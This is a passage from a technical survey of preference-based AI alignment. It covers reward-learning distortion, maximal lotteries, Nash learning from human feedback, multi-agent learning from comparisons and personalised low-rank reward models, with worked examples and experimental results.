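The loss can be much greater when the policy must stay close to a reference model. Suppose 5% of people get a utility of 1 from B and 0 from A or C. The other 95% get 1 from C, 0.22 from A and 0 from B. The training data contain C 100 times as often as A or B, so almost all comparisons of A or B are against C. B wins 5.9% of its comparisons with C, mainly because of the 5% who prefer it, and A wins 5.0%. B therefore gets a higher reward than A.

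That wouldn't matter if the policy could choose C, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference model almost never produces C and produces A and B equally often. A policy that stays close to it can only shift probability between A and B, and reward learning favors B, whose average utility is 0.05, about a quarter of A's 0.21. In examples like this, the loss grows exponentially with $\beta$. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion has no limit, even for a fixed $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues consider this a concern for the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models with a Bradley–Terry fit and compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

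These results require a large mismatch between the training data and the reference model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) examines that mismatch and gives a more favourable account of reward learning. According to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), Oko and colleagues prove that the distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$ if the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the reference model and limits extreme rewards before training the policy. That is the best possible growth rate, though the constant may be larger than optimal. A developer who collects comparisons of the reference model's own responses can therefore avoid the exponential loss without giving up the reward model.

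### Majority cycles and maximal lotteries

A reward model also has trouble with majority cycles. The two-to-one cycle mentioned earlier arises if three equal groups rank the responses as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | A | B | C |
| Second third | B | C | A |
| Last third | C | A | B |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Each individual's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit is again a tie. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that, in practice, chance variation in training would probably give one response a slightly higher reward. With a weak KL penalty, the policy would then favour that response heavily, although it is no better than the others.

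A maximal lottery chooses among the responses at random instead. Let $M(y,z)$ be the margin of $y$ over $z$, meaning the share of people who prefer $y$ minus the share who prefer $z$. A lottery $p$ gives each response a probability, and it is maximal if

$$\sum_{y,z}p(y)\,M(y,z)\,q(z)\ge 0\quad\text{for every lottery } q.$$

This is the solution of a game in which two players secretly pick responses $y$ and $z$, and the first player wins the margin $M(y,z)$ from the second. The game is zero-sum and symmetric, so each player can choose at random in a way that never loses on average, whatever the other does.

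In the cycle, every margin is $1/3$ or $-1/3$. If the lottery has probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, its average margins are

- $(c-b)/3$ against A,
- $(a-c)/3$ against B,
- $(b-a)/3$ against C.

None of these can be negative, so $c\ge b$, $a\ge c$ and $b\ge a$. All three probabilities are therefore one third, and each group gets its favourite a third of the time. The probabilities needn't be equal in other cycles. If 55% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 65% prefer C to A, the lottery chooses A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time.

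If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the earlier 60/40 example, it chooses A, whereas reward learning favours B.

### Why the lottery loses as little as possible

The maximal lottery's distortion is exactly $D(\beta)$, so no method can have a better worst case. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. For $\beta=4.6$, the share of people who choose $y$ over $z$ always satisfies

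$$P(y\succ z)-\tfrac12\;\le\;1.15\,\text{AvgUtil}(y)-0.49\,\text{AvgUtil}(z).$$

The first coefficient is $\beta/4$, the slope of the curve where the two utilities are equal. The second is 99% minus 50%, the advantage in win rate from the largest possible difference in utility. The two coefficients differ because the curve flattens as the difference in utility grows.

A maximal lottery wins at least half its comparisons with any rival, including the response with the highest average utility. If $y$ comes from the lottery and $z$ is that best response, the left side of the inequality can't be negative. The best average utility is therefore at most $1.15/0.49$, or 2.34, times the lottery's. Borda compares each response with random rivals and not directly with the best one, so its proof must use the inequality twice, which produces the square in its upper bound.

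The same argument holds when both players are limited to policies within a given KL divergence of a reference model, because the best permitted policy is then one of the rivals that the solution must match. In the example where reward learning chose B, about 70% of people's answers favour A in direct comparisons with B, and this method uses that win rate.

| Method | Distortion if the policy can change freely | Distortion if it must stay near a reference model |
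|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least $D(\beta)$ | at least $D(\beta)$ |
| Maximal lottery | $D(\beta)$ | $D(\beta)$ |
| Reward learning or DPO | at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, at most $D(\beta)^2$ | can grow exponentially, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

### Nash learning from human feedback

With a few responses, a computer can find the maximal lottery by solving a linear program. A language model has far too many possible responses for that. Munos and colleagues therefore proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy $\pi$ that solves

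$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery. As *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) puts it in terms of win rates, the resulting model wins at least half the time against any other model that gives one response.

The developer first trains a preference model that takes two responses together and predicts which one people will choose. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle. The policy then improves by self-play, in which it competes against its own earlier versions. In each round of one such method, Direct Nash Optimization, a response's reward $r_t(y)$ is its average win rate against responses from the current policy $\pi_t$, and the new policy is

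$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{r_t(y)/\eta},$$

where a larger $\eta$ means smaller changes.

Suppose the current policy in the cycle gives A 50% of the time and B and C 25% each. Against this mixture, C wins 54% of the time, A 50% and B 46%. With $\eta=0.1$, the next policy gives C 36% of the time and B only 16%. Once C becomes common, B does well against it and its share starts to rise. The policy can keep moving round the cycle, but its average over many rounds approaches one third for each response.

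With a KL penalty for both players, the game has a single solution, and self-play can converge to it directly. Gölz and colleagues show that this solution keeps the optimal guarantee when it is compared with policies no further from the reference model.

### Objections and replies

Some people will dislike an assistant that chooses its answer at random, because two users could ask the same question and get different answers, and one of them might get the answer they like least. Defenders can reply that language models already sample their responses, and that a maximal lottery puts all its probability on one answer whenever a Condorcet winner exists. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that when there is no such winner, a spread of answers represents the lack of consensus better than a choice that depends on chance events in training. That argument doesn't help a group that needs a single decision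 for everyone, and a random choice may be hard to justify in that case.

Near-duplicate responses can also cause sudden changes in what a maximal lottery chooses. Exact copies don't affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that approximate copies can, however close they are. Suppose A beats B by 50.1% to 49.9%, so the lottery always chooses A. If a slightly better paraphrase of B beats both A and B by the same narrow margin, the lottery always chooses the paraphrase. The guarantee on average utility holds before and after the switch, and a KL penalty makes the change more gradual, but neither ensures the stable behaviour that a developer may want.

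In the same example, a bare majority always gets its preferred answer and the minority never does. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes an alternative that represents groups roughly in proportion to their size. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses maximal lotteries to choose among language models and shows that the lotteries can favour models that do very badly on certain tasks or for certain users. Its robust lotteries maximise the worst-case win rate over plausible changes in the mix of preferences.

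Brodkey and colleagues measured this problem with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. Each method learned a policy from one simulated comparison per person in the training data. They then used other people's ratings to measure how much utility each policy lost in six overlapping groups. They repeated the test with ratings of six answers to a question, written by a language model in the role of different people. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-off group, relative to the best single lottery for that group.

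| Policy | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| One lottery for everyone, from Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probability for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Lottery that depends on a user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

For the coffees, Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-off group would have done better with equal probabilities. The losses were moderate even though the simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher, a case in which $D(\beta)$ is infinite. The worst-case bound can therefore be much too pessimistic about real populations.

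Nash learning still depends only on win rates, so it has all the limits described earlier. But no method can do better in the worst case when each person gives only one anonymous comparison. A better guarantee requires richer data or more knowledge of the population.

### Comparisons with reward-based training

Maura-Rivero and colleagues report controlled experiments in which training for a maximal lottery followed majority preferences and handled cyclic ones better than standard reward learning. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the game to more than two players and reports better results than its baselines on reasoning, following instructions and matching preferences.

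The detailed results of Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, show how hard such gains are to interpret. They tested the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization on two small open models. Each of its three rounds had four steps:

1. The current model wrote five responses to each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a sixth.
2. GPT-4o rated all six on a scale from 0 to 6.
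3. The researchers paired responses rated at least 5 with clearly worse ones, usually at least two points lower, and added some pairs from earlier rounds.
4. They trained the model on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the current model as the reference.

The table shows how often GPT-4o, as the judge, preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4o's own, after an adjustment for length.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
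|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| DPO on an existing dataset | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| Direct Nash Optimization | 45.3% | 18.4% |

The gains over DPO are 8.3 and 11.4 percentage points, but DPO learned from an existing set of responses, many by older models, while the other method used fresh responses and GPT-4o's answers. In separate runs with Llama, removing GPT-4o's answers, leaving out the earlier pairs, or keeping only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer won each lowered the result by 6 to 10 points. Tsai and colleagues also tried DPO with fresh responses, but it scored below the original model after little tuning, and they draw no conclusion from that.

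The ratings are a bigger problem for using these results as evidence for the theory. A single rating per response always produces a consistent order, so the training data for a prompt can't contain a cycle within one round. The practical method therefore drops the feature that distinguishes Nash learning from reward learning, and its gains probably come from better training data. GPT-4o was also the teacher, the opponent and the judge, and each result comes from a single training run. Mistral's answers grew to more than five times their original length, and the adjustment may not fully correct for this.

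### A Markov chain of preferred responses

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash learning is too pessimistic, because it prepares for the opponent that would do it the most harm. They propose a procedure that starts with a response from the reference model and repeatedly replaces it with one that people tend to prefer. If the current response is $x$, the chance that the next one is $y$ is

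$$P(x\to y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{U(x,y)}}{\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{U(x,z)}},$$

where $U(x,y)$ measures how strongly people prefer $y$ to $x$. This is a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. After many steps, the probability of each response settles at a fixed value, and these values define the new policy.

In the cycle, $U$ could be the logarithm of the odds, so that a two-to-one win counts as $\log 2$. If the reference model gives the three responses equally often, the chain moves from A to C, which beats A, with probability $4/7$, stays at A with probability $2/7$, and moves to B with probability $1/7$. The other responses follow the same pattern, so in the long run the chain is at each response a third of the time, which matches the probabilities in a maximal lottery.

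The methods can disagree when there is no cycle. Suppose $U$ is ten times the win rate minus one half, and the reference model again gives all three responses equally often. In the 60/40 example, their policies would be:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward equal to average $U$ against the reference model | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| Nash learning with a KL penalty | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| Markov chain | 56% | 32% | 12% |

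The Markov chain favours the majority's choice, A, but outputs C more often than the other two methods do, even though everyone prefers B to C. A beats B and C by the same margin, so the chain moves from A to B and to C equally often.

Koriyama and Liang prove that the chain converges quickly. If no response beats another by more than two to one and $U$ is the logarithm of the odds, the distance to the final policy shrinks by at least 30% each step. They also show that all three methods give the same policy when $U$ is exactly a difference between two scores. When $U$ is close to such a difference, the Markov chain and a natural form of self-play both start with a step that is nearly the same as reward learning. The second step adds almost the same correction for cycles in both, and later steps change little. A developer whose data have only weak cycles could therefore stop after two steps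 of either method.

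## Training teams of agents from comparisons of joint behaviour

Self-play trains a single policy, but many systems contain several agents with separate policies, such as robots that share a warehouse or language models that act as programmer and tester on the same software project. In these systems, the best action for one agent depends on what the others do. Preference-based multi-agent reinforcement learning trains all the agents from comparisons of their joint behaviour.

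Each option in a comparison is a trajectory, a recording of the situation and every agent's action at each step. An annotator can choose the better recording for the team as a whole, or make a separate choice on behalf of each agent. In the second case, the learner fits a reward $r_i(s,a)$ for each agent $i$, where $s$ is the situation and $a$ is the joint action, a list of what all the agents do. The Bradley–Terry model adds up the rewards over the $H$ steps of each recording:

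$$P(\tau\succ_i\tau')=\sigma\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_i(s_h,a_h)-\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_i(s'_h,a'_h)\Big).$$

When each comparison gives one choice for the whole team, a single shared reward replaces the separate ones. This reward depends on the whole joint action, so it can represent interactions of any order, although high-order interactions are as hard to learn as they were for Ana's outings.

Judging the team as a whole takes only one answer per pair of recordings, but the annotator has to follow every agent at once. Judging each agent separately is simpler, but takes one answer per agent for each pair. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes an intermediate design for agents linked in a network, in which each agent's evaluator compares recordings of that agent and its neighbours up to a fixed number of links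 away.

### Nash equilibrium

If all the agents share one reward, the learner can look for the policies that maximise it. If their rewards differ, usually no set of policies is best for everyone, and the standard target is a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. The Nash gap measures how far a set of policies $\pi$ is from an equilibrium:

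$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=\sum_i\Big[\max_{\pi'_i}V_i(\pi'_i,\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi)\Big].$$

Here $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward and $\pi_{-i}$ are the other agents' policies. The gap is the sum of what each agent could gain by changing only its own policy, so it is zero at an equilibrium.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ask in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* what data a learner needs to find an equilibrium when it has a fixed set of comparisons and can't try anything out. With a single agent, the data only needs to cover the best policy. The learner can be pessimistic and assume that anything it has rarely seen is bad. It may overlook a good action, but it will still find a policy about as good as the one the data covers.

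Pessimism isn't enough with several agents, because an agent might do better by leaving the supposed equilibrium for an unseen action. Zhang and colleagues prove this with two one-step games. The first agent chooses up or down to maximize the payoff, and the second chooses left or right to minimize it.

| Joint action | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up, left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up, right | 1 | 0 |
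| Down, left | 0 | 1 |
| Down, right | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium in game 1 is for the first agent to go up and the second to go left. In game 2, it is down and right. Suppose the data contain only these two joint actions. Both have a payoff of 0.5 in both games, so every comparison is an even split and the data can't be used to distinguish the games. If the learner makes the first agent go up with probability $p$ and the second go left with probability $q$, the Nash gap is $0.5(2-p-q)$ in game 1 and $0.5(p+q)$ in game 2. The two gaps add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, however many comparisons there are.

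### Unilateral coverage

If the data included one more joint action, up and right, the second agent's comparisons would show whether moving from left to right helps or hurts it. Unilateral coverage means that the data include an equilibrium and every change that one agent could make to it alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that such coverage is enough to find an approximate equilibrium when rewards and transitions between situations are linear in known features.

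The algorithm estimates the value of each agent's current policy pessimistically and the value of its best alternative optimistically. Subtracting the first from the second gives an estimate of what the agent could gain by switching, which errs on the high side as a precaution. The algorithm picks the policies that minimize the sum of these estimates across agents. Alternatives that the data covers poorly have high optimistic values, so the algorithm avoids policies if agents might do better by switching to such alternatives.

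Unilateral coverage requires data on far fewer joint actions than full coverage does. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but a deterministic equilibrium and the joint actions that differ from it by one agent's action total only 46. However, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, object that the condition is circular, because a developer has to know the equilibrium to check whether the data cover it. They instead require the data to cover a known reference policy and each agent's departures from it, and they use a KL penalty to keep every agent near its reference policy.

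A developer can check that condition in advance. Chen and Zhang also prove that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ data points, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ in earlier results. But the equilibrium they find is for the game with the penalty included. Their bound also contains the factor $e^{\eta m}$ for $m$ agents, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. With ten agents and $\eta=1$, this factor is about 22,000. They also assume one-step games and numerical rewards, so the result doesn't yet cover learning from comparisons.

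### Making the method work in practice

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for the theorem is too slow to use, so in their experiments they fit a reward with a neural network and then train the agents on it. They add two terms to deal with problems that arise.

One problem is that a comparison depends only on the total reward of each recording. A model that assigns 1 to each of ten steps fits the answers as well as one that assigns 10 to the last step, but the second gives the agents little guidance on the way. The researchers therefore add a smoothness penalty to the logistic loss:

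$$\frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\big\|r(s_h,a_h)-r(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})\big\|^2.$$

This term selects one of the reward functions that fit the comparisons, but the comparisons provide no evidence that the true reward is smooth.

The fitted reward may also be far too high for behaviour that is missing from the data. The researchers therefore train another model to imitate the data and add $\lambda\log\pi_b(a\mid s)$ to the reward at every step, where $\pi_b(a\mid s)$ is the probability that this model gives to the joint action. With $\lambda=1$, this lowers the reward by 0.7 for a joint action with a probability of 50% and by 4.6 for one with a probability of 1%.

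The researchers tested the method in four simulated tasks. In Spread, agents try to cover several landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents must reach a target that only the other knows at first. In Tag, a group of predators chases faster prey, and in Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen. The researchers used no human participants and simulated the labels by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the true returns. They then varied the kinds of teams in the data while keeping the total number of recordings the same. The table gives average returns for three of the tasks, where higher is better.

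| Teams in the data | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | −21.0 | −29.0 | 3.4 |
| Three parts experts, one part random agents | −21.0 | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| Two parts experts, one part experts with one weaker agent, one part random agents | −21.0 | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| Equal parts of these three and of weaker teams | −21.2 | −18.9 | 238.9 |

Replacing some expert recordings with ones in which a single agent was weaker made a large difference in Overcooked, as the theory would suggest. It made no difference in Reference, where adding random agents was enough. In Spread, the mix of recordings hardly mattered. In Tag, which requires precise movements, the share of expert data mattered more than variety.

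These results don't test the theorem directly, because the scores are returns, not Nash gaps, and the practical method maximises the sum of the agents' rewards instead of searching for an equilibrium. Varied data may have helped simply because expert teams all do about equally well, so comparisons between them are nearly random and reveal little about the reward. In Reference, a reward model trained only on experts gave almost no useful signal.

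The pessimism term was essential in Overcooked, where the return was zero without it and 239 with $\lambda=10$. The smoothness penalty improved the return from −22.2 to −20.8 in Spread and from −21.9 to −18.9 in Reference, but it didn't help in Tag or Overcooked.

### Corrupted comparisons

Someone who wants to manipulate the agents could tamper with the data. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker can inspect the whole dataset and replace a share $\epsilon$ of it, both recordings and labels. Their algorithms fit each agent's reward with a robust version of the usual method, keep a set of plausible rewards around that estimate, and look for policies with a small Nash gap.

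The harm an attacker can do depends on coverage. If the data cover every direction of the features, the guaranteed Nash gap grows almost in proportion to $\epsilon$. With only unilateral coverage, it grows with $\sqrt\epsilon$. Reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% therefore cuts this part of the guaranteed error by a factor of almost four in the first case but only two in the second. Nika and colleagues leave open whether a better method could improve on the square root. The bound for full coverage also contains a factor of at least $e^H$, which is about 485 million for recordings of 20 steps.

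Both algorithms would also take too long to run, so Nika and colleagues offer a faster one for a weaker target, a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a shared random signal can coordinate the agents' actions, as a traffic light does, and no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and follow its own policy. The new algorithm keeps the square-root dependence on $\epsilon$.

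### An equilibrium can be a bad outcome

Suppose three agents decide whether Ana, Ben and Chloe go to the quiz, and the agents all share Ana's utility, which is 1 if everyone goes and 0 otherwise. Nobody going is a Nash equilibrium, because sending one friend alone leaves the utility at 0. A dataset with unilateral coverage of this equilibrium could contain only the plans in which at most one friend goes. Every comparison would then be a tie, and a learner could find policies with a Nash gap of zero without learning that it is better for everyone to go.

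When agents have different rewards, the type of comparison matters too. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The modified version below subtracts 4 from each player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates.

| First player, second player | Original payoffs | Modified payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 0, 1 |
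| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In both games, defecting is better for a player by 2 if the other cooperates and by 1 if the other defects. If we compare a player's own moves while holding the other player's move fixed, the same move is therefore preferred in both games, and with the same Bradley–Terry choice frequencies because the gaps are equal. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of either game. But in the original game both players would be better off if they both cooperated, while in the modified game no other outcome is better for either player.

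To tell the games apart, the learner needs comparisons in which the other player's move also changes. If that move is fixed, any part of a player's payoff that depends only on it cancels out. When each player compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, both choose cooperation in the original game and defection in the modified one.

Zhang and colleagues' data consist of complete recordings, so they can include this comparison. But unilateral coverage of mutual defection doesn't guarantee that they do, because both players must change their actions to reach mutual cooperation.

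### Games in which agents learn only which move is better

In *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback*, Barakat (2026) studies how much agents can learn from comparisons of their own moves, which are continuous, like a speed or a price. An agent learns which of two moves is better given what the others are doing, but not by how much, and the comparisons may contain some errors.

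These answers determine which moves are best responses, and therefore the pure Nash equilibria, in which nobody acts at random. They don't determine an agent's regret, which is how much more it would have earned by always making the single move that was best in hindsight. Suppose a robot always uses the north corridor, which takes 4 minutes when free and 6 when another robot is using it, while the south corridor always takes 5. If the other robot uses the north corridor every second time, always going south would have taken just as long, so the regret is zero. If a busy north corridor takes 8 minutes instead, always going south would have saved 2 minutes every two trips, so the regret keeps growing, even though the answer to every comparison is the same as before.

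Coarse correlated equilibria have the same problem because they also average gains and losses over the other agents' moves. Barakat proves that, when the sets of possible moves are closed and bounded, a random plan must always select a pure Nash equilibrium to be a coarse correlated equilibrium under every payoff function that fits the comparisons. Nika and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that their frequencies reveal the sizes of the payoff gaps.

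| Data | What unlimited data determine for each agent |
|---|---|
| Which of its own moves is better | Best responses, and so the pure Nash equilibria |
| Bradley–Terry frequencies for its own moves | Also its regret, and so the coarse correlated equilibria |
| Bradley–Terry frequencies for any two joint outcomes | Also which equilibrium is better for it |

Barakat's learning method uses only the first kind of data. In each round, every agent picks a random direction, compares two moves at equal distances on either side of its current one along that direction, and shifts towards the preferred move. The size of the shift doesn't depend on how strong the preference is. Whatever the other agents do, a version of regret that ignores preference strength grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{dT}/\nu$ over $T$ rounds, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of a move and answers are correct with probability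 $1/2+\nu$.

Under some conditions on the shape of the payoffs, the moves also converge to the set of Nash equilibria in ordinal potential games. In these games, one common function ranks every agent's own moves as that agent would. The agents may still dislike the result. A method that uses only these comparisons has to treat the two versions of the prisoner's dilemma alike.

### Credit assignment and additive values

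If an annotator prefers one recording of a team to another, the learner still has to work out which agents made the difference. This is the problem of credit assignment. A common approach, the value-decomposition network, starts from the team's value $Q(s,a)$, which is the total reward it can expect after taking joint action $a$ in situation $s$, and writes it as a sum:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(s,a_i).$$

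Each agent can then choose the action with the highest $Q_i$, and together these choices maximise the sum. For five agents with ten actions each, this method needs 50 numbers per situation instead of 100,000. Zhang and colleagues used it to train their agents, and their reward model also added up separate terms for the agents' actions.

For a given situation, an additive value has interaction order one. Suppose two robots can each lift one end of a table. The result is worth 1 if both lift, −1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does, so the pair term is 3. If each robot lifts a fifth of the time in the data, independently of the other, the additive model with the smallest squared error gives lifting a value 0.4 lower than not lifting. Neither robot then lifts, although lifting together is best. If each had lifted more than a third of the time, the additive model would have given lifting the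 higher value, and both would lift.

QMIX, another popular method, replaces the sum with a function that rises with every $Q_i$. This allows more kinds of teamwork, but each robot's ranking of its own actions still can't depend on what the other does at the same moment. The restriction is less severe when events unfold over time. If one robot can see that the other has already taken hold of the table, that fact is part of the situation $s$, so the value of lifting can depend on it.

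### One choice per team or one per agent

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, use one choice per team and don't train a separate reward model. Like direct preference optimization, their method uses a relation between rewards and optimal behaviour:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next situation and $\gamma$ is a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Substituting the right side into the Bradley–Terry formula lets the learner fit $Q$ directly to the comparisons. The team's value is a weighted sum of the agents' own values. A network computes the weights from the joint observations and actions, which makes the model more flexible than a plain sum. Each agent then learns to imitate its actions in the data, giving more weight to those that were part of a good joint action.

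Bui and colleagues tested this on 19 battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, using 2,000 pairs of recordings for each. They labelled the pairs in two ways, with a rule that prefers the recording from the better-trained team and by asking GPT-4o. The table gives the average win rates over all 19 scenarios, in per cent.

| Method | Labels from the rule | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
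| Separate preference learning for each agent | 22.8 | 26.6 |
| Reward model first, then training | 24.4 | 29.5 |
| Imitating the preferred recordings | 25.8 | 29.9 |
| Same approach as O-MAPL, with a plain sum | 32.5 | 35.6 |
| O-MAPL | 35.1 | 38.5 |

Fitting one value for the whole team accounts for most of the gain over separate learning. Using learned weights instead of a plain sum adds less than 3 points, while results within a scenario typically vary by around 20 points. In three simulated robot tasks, O-MAPL's return was 25% higher than the best alternative's in one and about 2% higher in the other two.

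*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each agent its own evaluator. Its method, MAGPIE, fits a reward for every agent, adds the rewards together, and trains the team on the total with QMIX. The paper proves, under strong assumptions, that maximising the total leads to a Nash equilibrium. An evaluator must prefer a change in its agent's behaviour exactly when the change is good for the team, and an agent's gain must always exceed the combined losses of the others.

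Selfish evaluators in the prisoner's dilemma would violate both conditions. If both players are cooperating and one switches to defection, the defector gains 2 and the other loses 3. MAGPIE adds a penalty when an agent's preferred recording has a lower total reward than the rejected one, but the penalty can't make up for an evaluator who ignores the team. The sum also depends on the scale of each reward, so an agent whose evaluator answers more consistently gets more influence over the team's behaviour.

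In Spread, Reference, a third particle task and a simulated phone production line, MAGPIE did about as well as QMIX trained on the true reward. Scripts made all the comparisons, which makes this result less surprising. In Spread, for example, the script scored an agent on its distance to the landmarks and its collisions, and the true reward depends on nearly the same things.

MAGPIE also outperformed two methods that learn from one choice per team. But whenever the agents' scripts disagreed, the researchers gave those methods a random label, to imitate an overwhelmed human judge. The comparison therefore assumes, without testing it, that people can't judge whole teams when the agents' interests conflict.

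| Study | Choices for each pair of recordings | How the agents' contributions combine | Who made the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One per agent | Sum of values | A formula based on the true returns |
| Bui and colleagues | One per team | Weighted sum of values | A rule or GPT-4o |
| Mu and colleagues | One per agent | Sum of rewards, then QMIX | Scripts for each role |

None of these experiments used comparisons made by people, and Bui and colleagues report that no human-labelled preference dataset for multi-agent learning existed when they ran theirs. The results show that the algorithms can recover a reward from consistent labels, but the experiments did not test whether people can follow several agents at once or agree on which agent deserves credit.

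People can also assign credit in words. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *M³HF* (2025), a person watches recordings of Overcooked and might comment that the red chef should get the onion. A language model identifies which agent the comment is about and chooses a reward from a list of templates, here one that increases as the red chef gets closer to the onion. The method needs at most five rounds of comments during training, and it outperformed strong baselines. The onion reward concerns only one agent, so a comment about teamwork would need a different template, such as a reward for reaching a certain state of the kitchen.

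## Serving several stakeholders when comparisons are linked to people

In multi-agent training, each comparison can be labeled with the agent it is about, which lets the learner fit one reward per agent. If a developer records who gave each answer, the learner can also fit one reward per person. But most people give only a few answers, which makes their individual rewards harder to estimate, and someone still has to decide how to combine the rewards when everyone must share one output.

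### Shared components and personal weights

Low-rank reward models deal with the shortage of answers by letting people share most of the model. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, assume that every person's reward is a mixture of the same few components:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{B}w_{ib}\,R_b(x,y).$$

The components $R_b$ are the same for everyone, and person $i$ has weights $w_{ib}$ that are never negative and add up to one. The method has three steps:

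1. An existing reward model turns every prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. The learner fits the components, which are weighted sums of those numbers, together with everyone's personal weights. It minimises the logistic loss, averaged within each person first, so someone who answered 100 questions counts no more than someone who answered five.
3. For a new person, the learner keeps the components fixed and fits only the personal weights.

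Suppose the components measure detail and humour. One response scores 2 for detail and 0 for humour, and another scores 0 for detail and 1 for humour. If Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the model predicts that she picks the detailed response 80% of the time. If Ben's are 0.1 and 0.9, it predicts that he picks that response 33% of the time. For 1,000 people, a separate weighted sum for each person would need about 4.1 million numbers in total, but ten components with personal weights need about 51,000.

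The table compares LoRe with a single Bradley–Terry model for everyone. The figures are percentages of new choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Data | One model for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very different preferences | 86.4 | 93.8 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 40 annotators | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| PRISM, 1,286 people judging chatbot responses | 62.5 | 71.0 |

The simulated users were mixtures of ten existing reward models, which is what LoRe assumes. PRISM is a better test, and LoRe also reached 71.0% there for people whose answers weren't used to fit the components. The size of the gain is surprising because these people supplied fewer than four comparisons each on average. If everyone had the same weights, LoRe would be a weighted sum of the same 4,096 numbers as the single model, so the gain must come from the personal weights or from differences in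 training. PRISM participants gave feedback on their own conversations, so the results don't measure concern for other users.

LoRe needs repeated, labelled answers from the same people. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) could fit LoRe and similar models on only one of its test families, because in the others each prompt came from a different user with no recorded comparisons. A written profile of the user could substitute for these comparisons, but *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that whether a profile helped depended on the underlying model.

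### A jury of reward models

Once each person has a reward model, a voting rule can combine the models' rankings. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a pipeline in which a language model writes several candidate responses, each personal reward model in a jury ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one that the user sees. Scaling up all of a model's weights by the same factor doesn't change its ranking, so people who answer more consistently get no extra influence, but the vote also ignores how strongly each person cares.

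Freedman tested the pipeline on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, setting their weights on six moral values by hand. The fitted models ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs as the simulated people would. The table shows which numbered response won most often when juries of 30 included people from all three centuries.

| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
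|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
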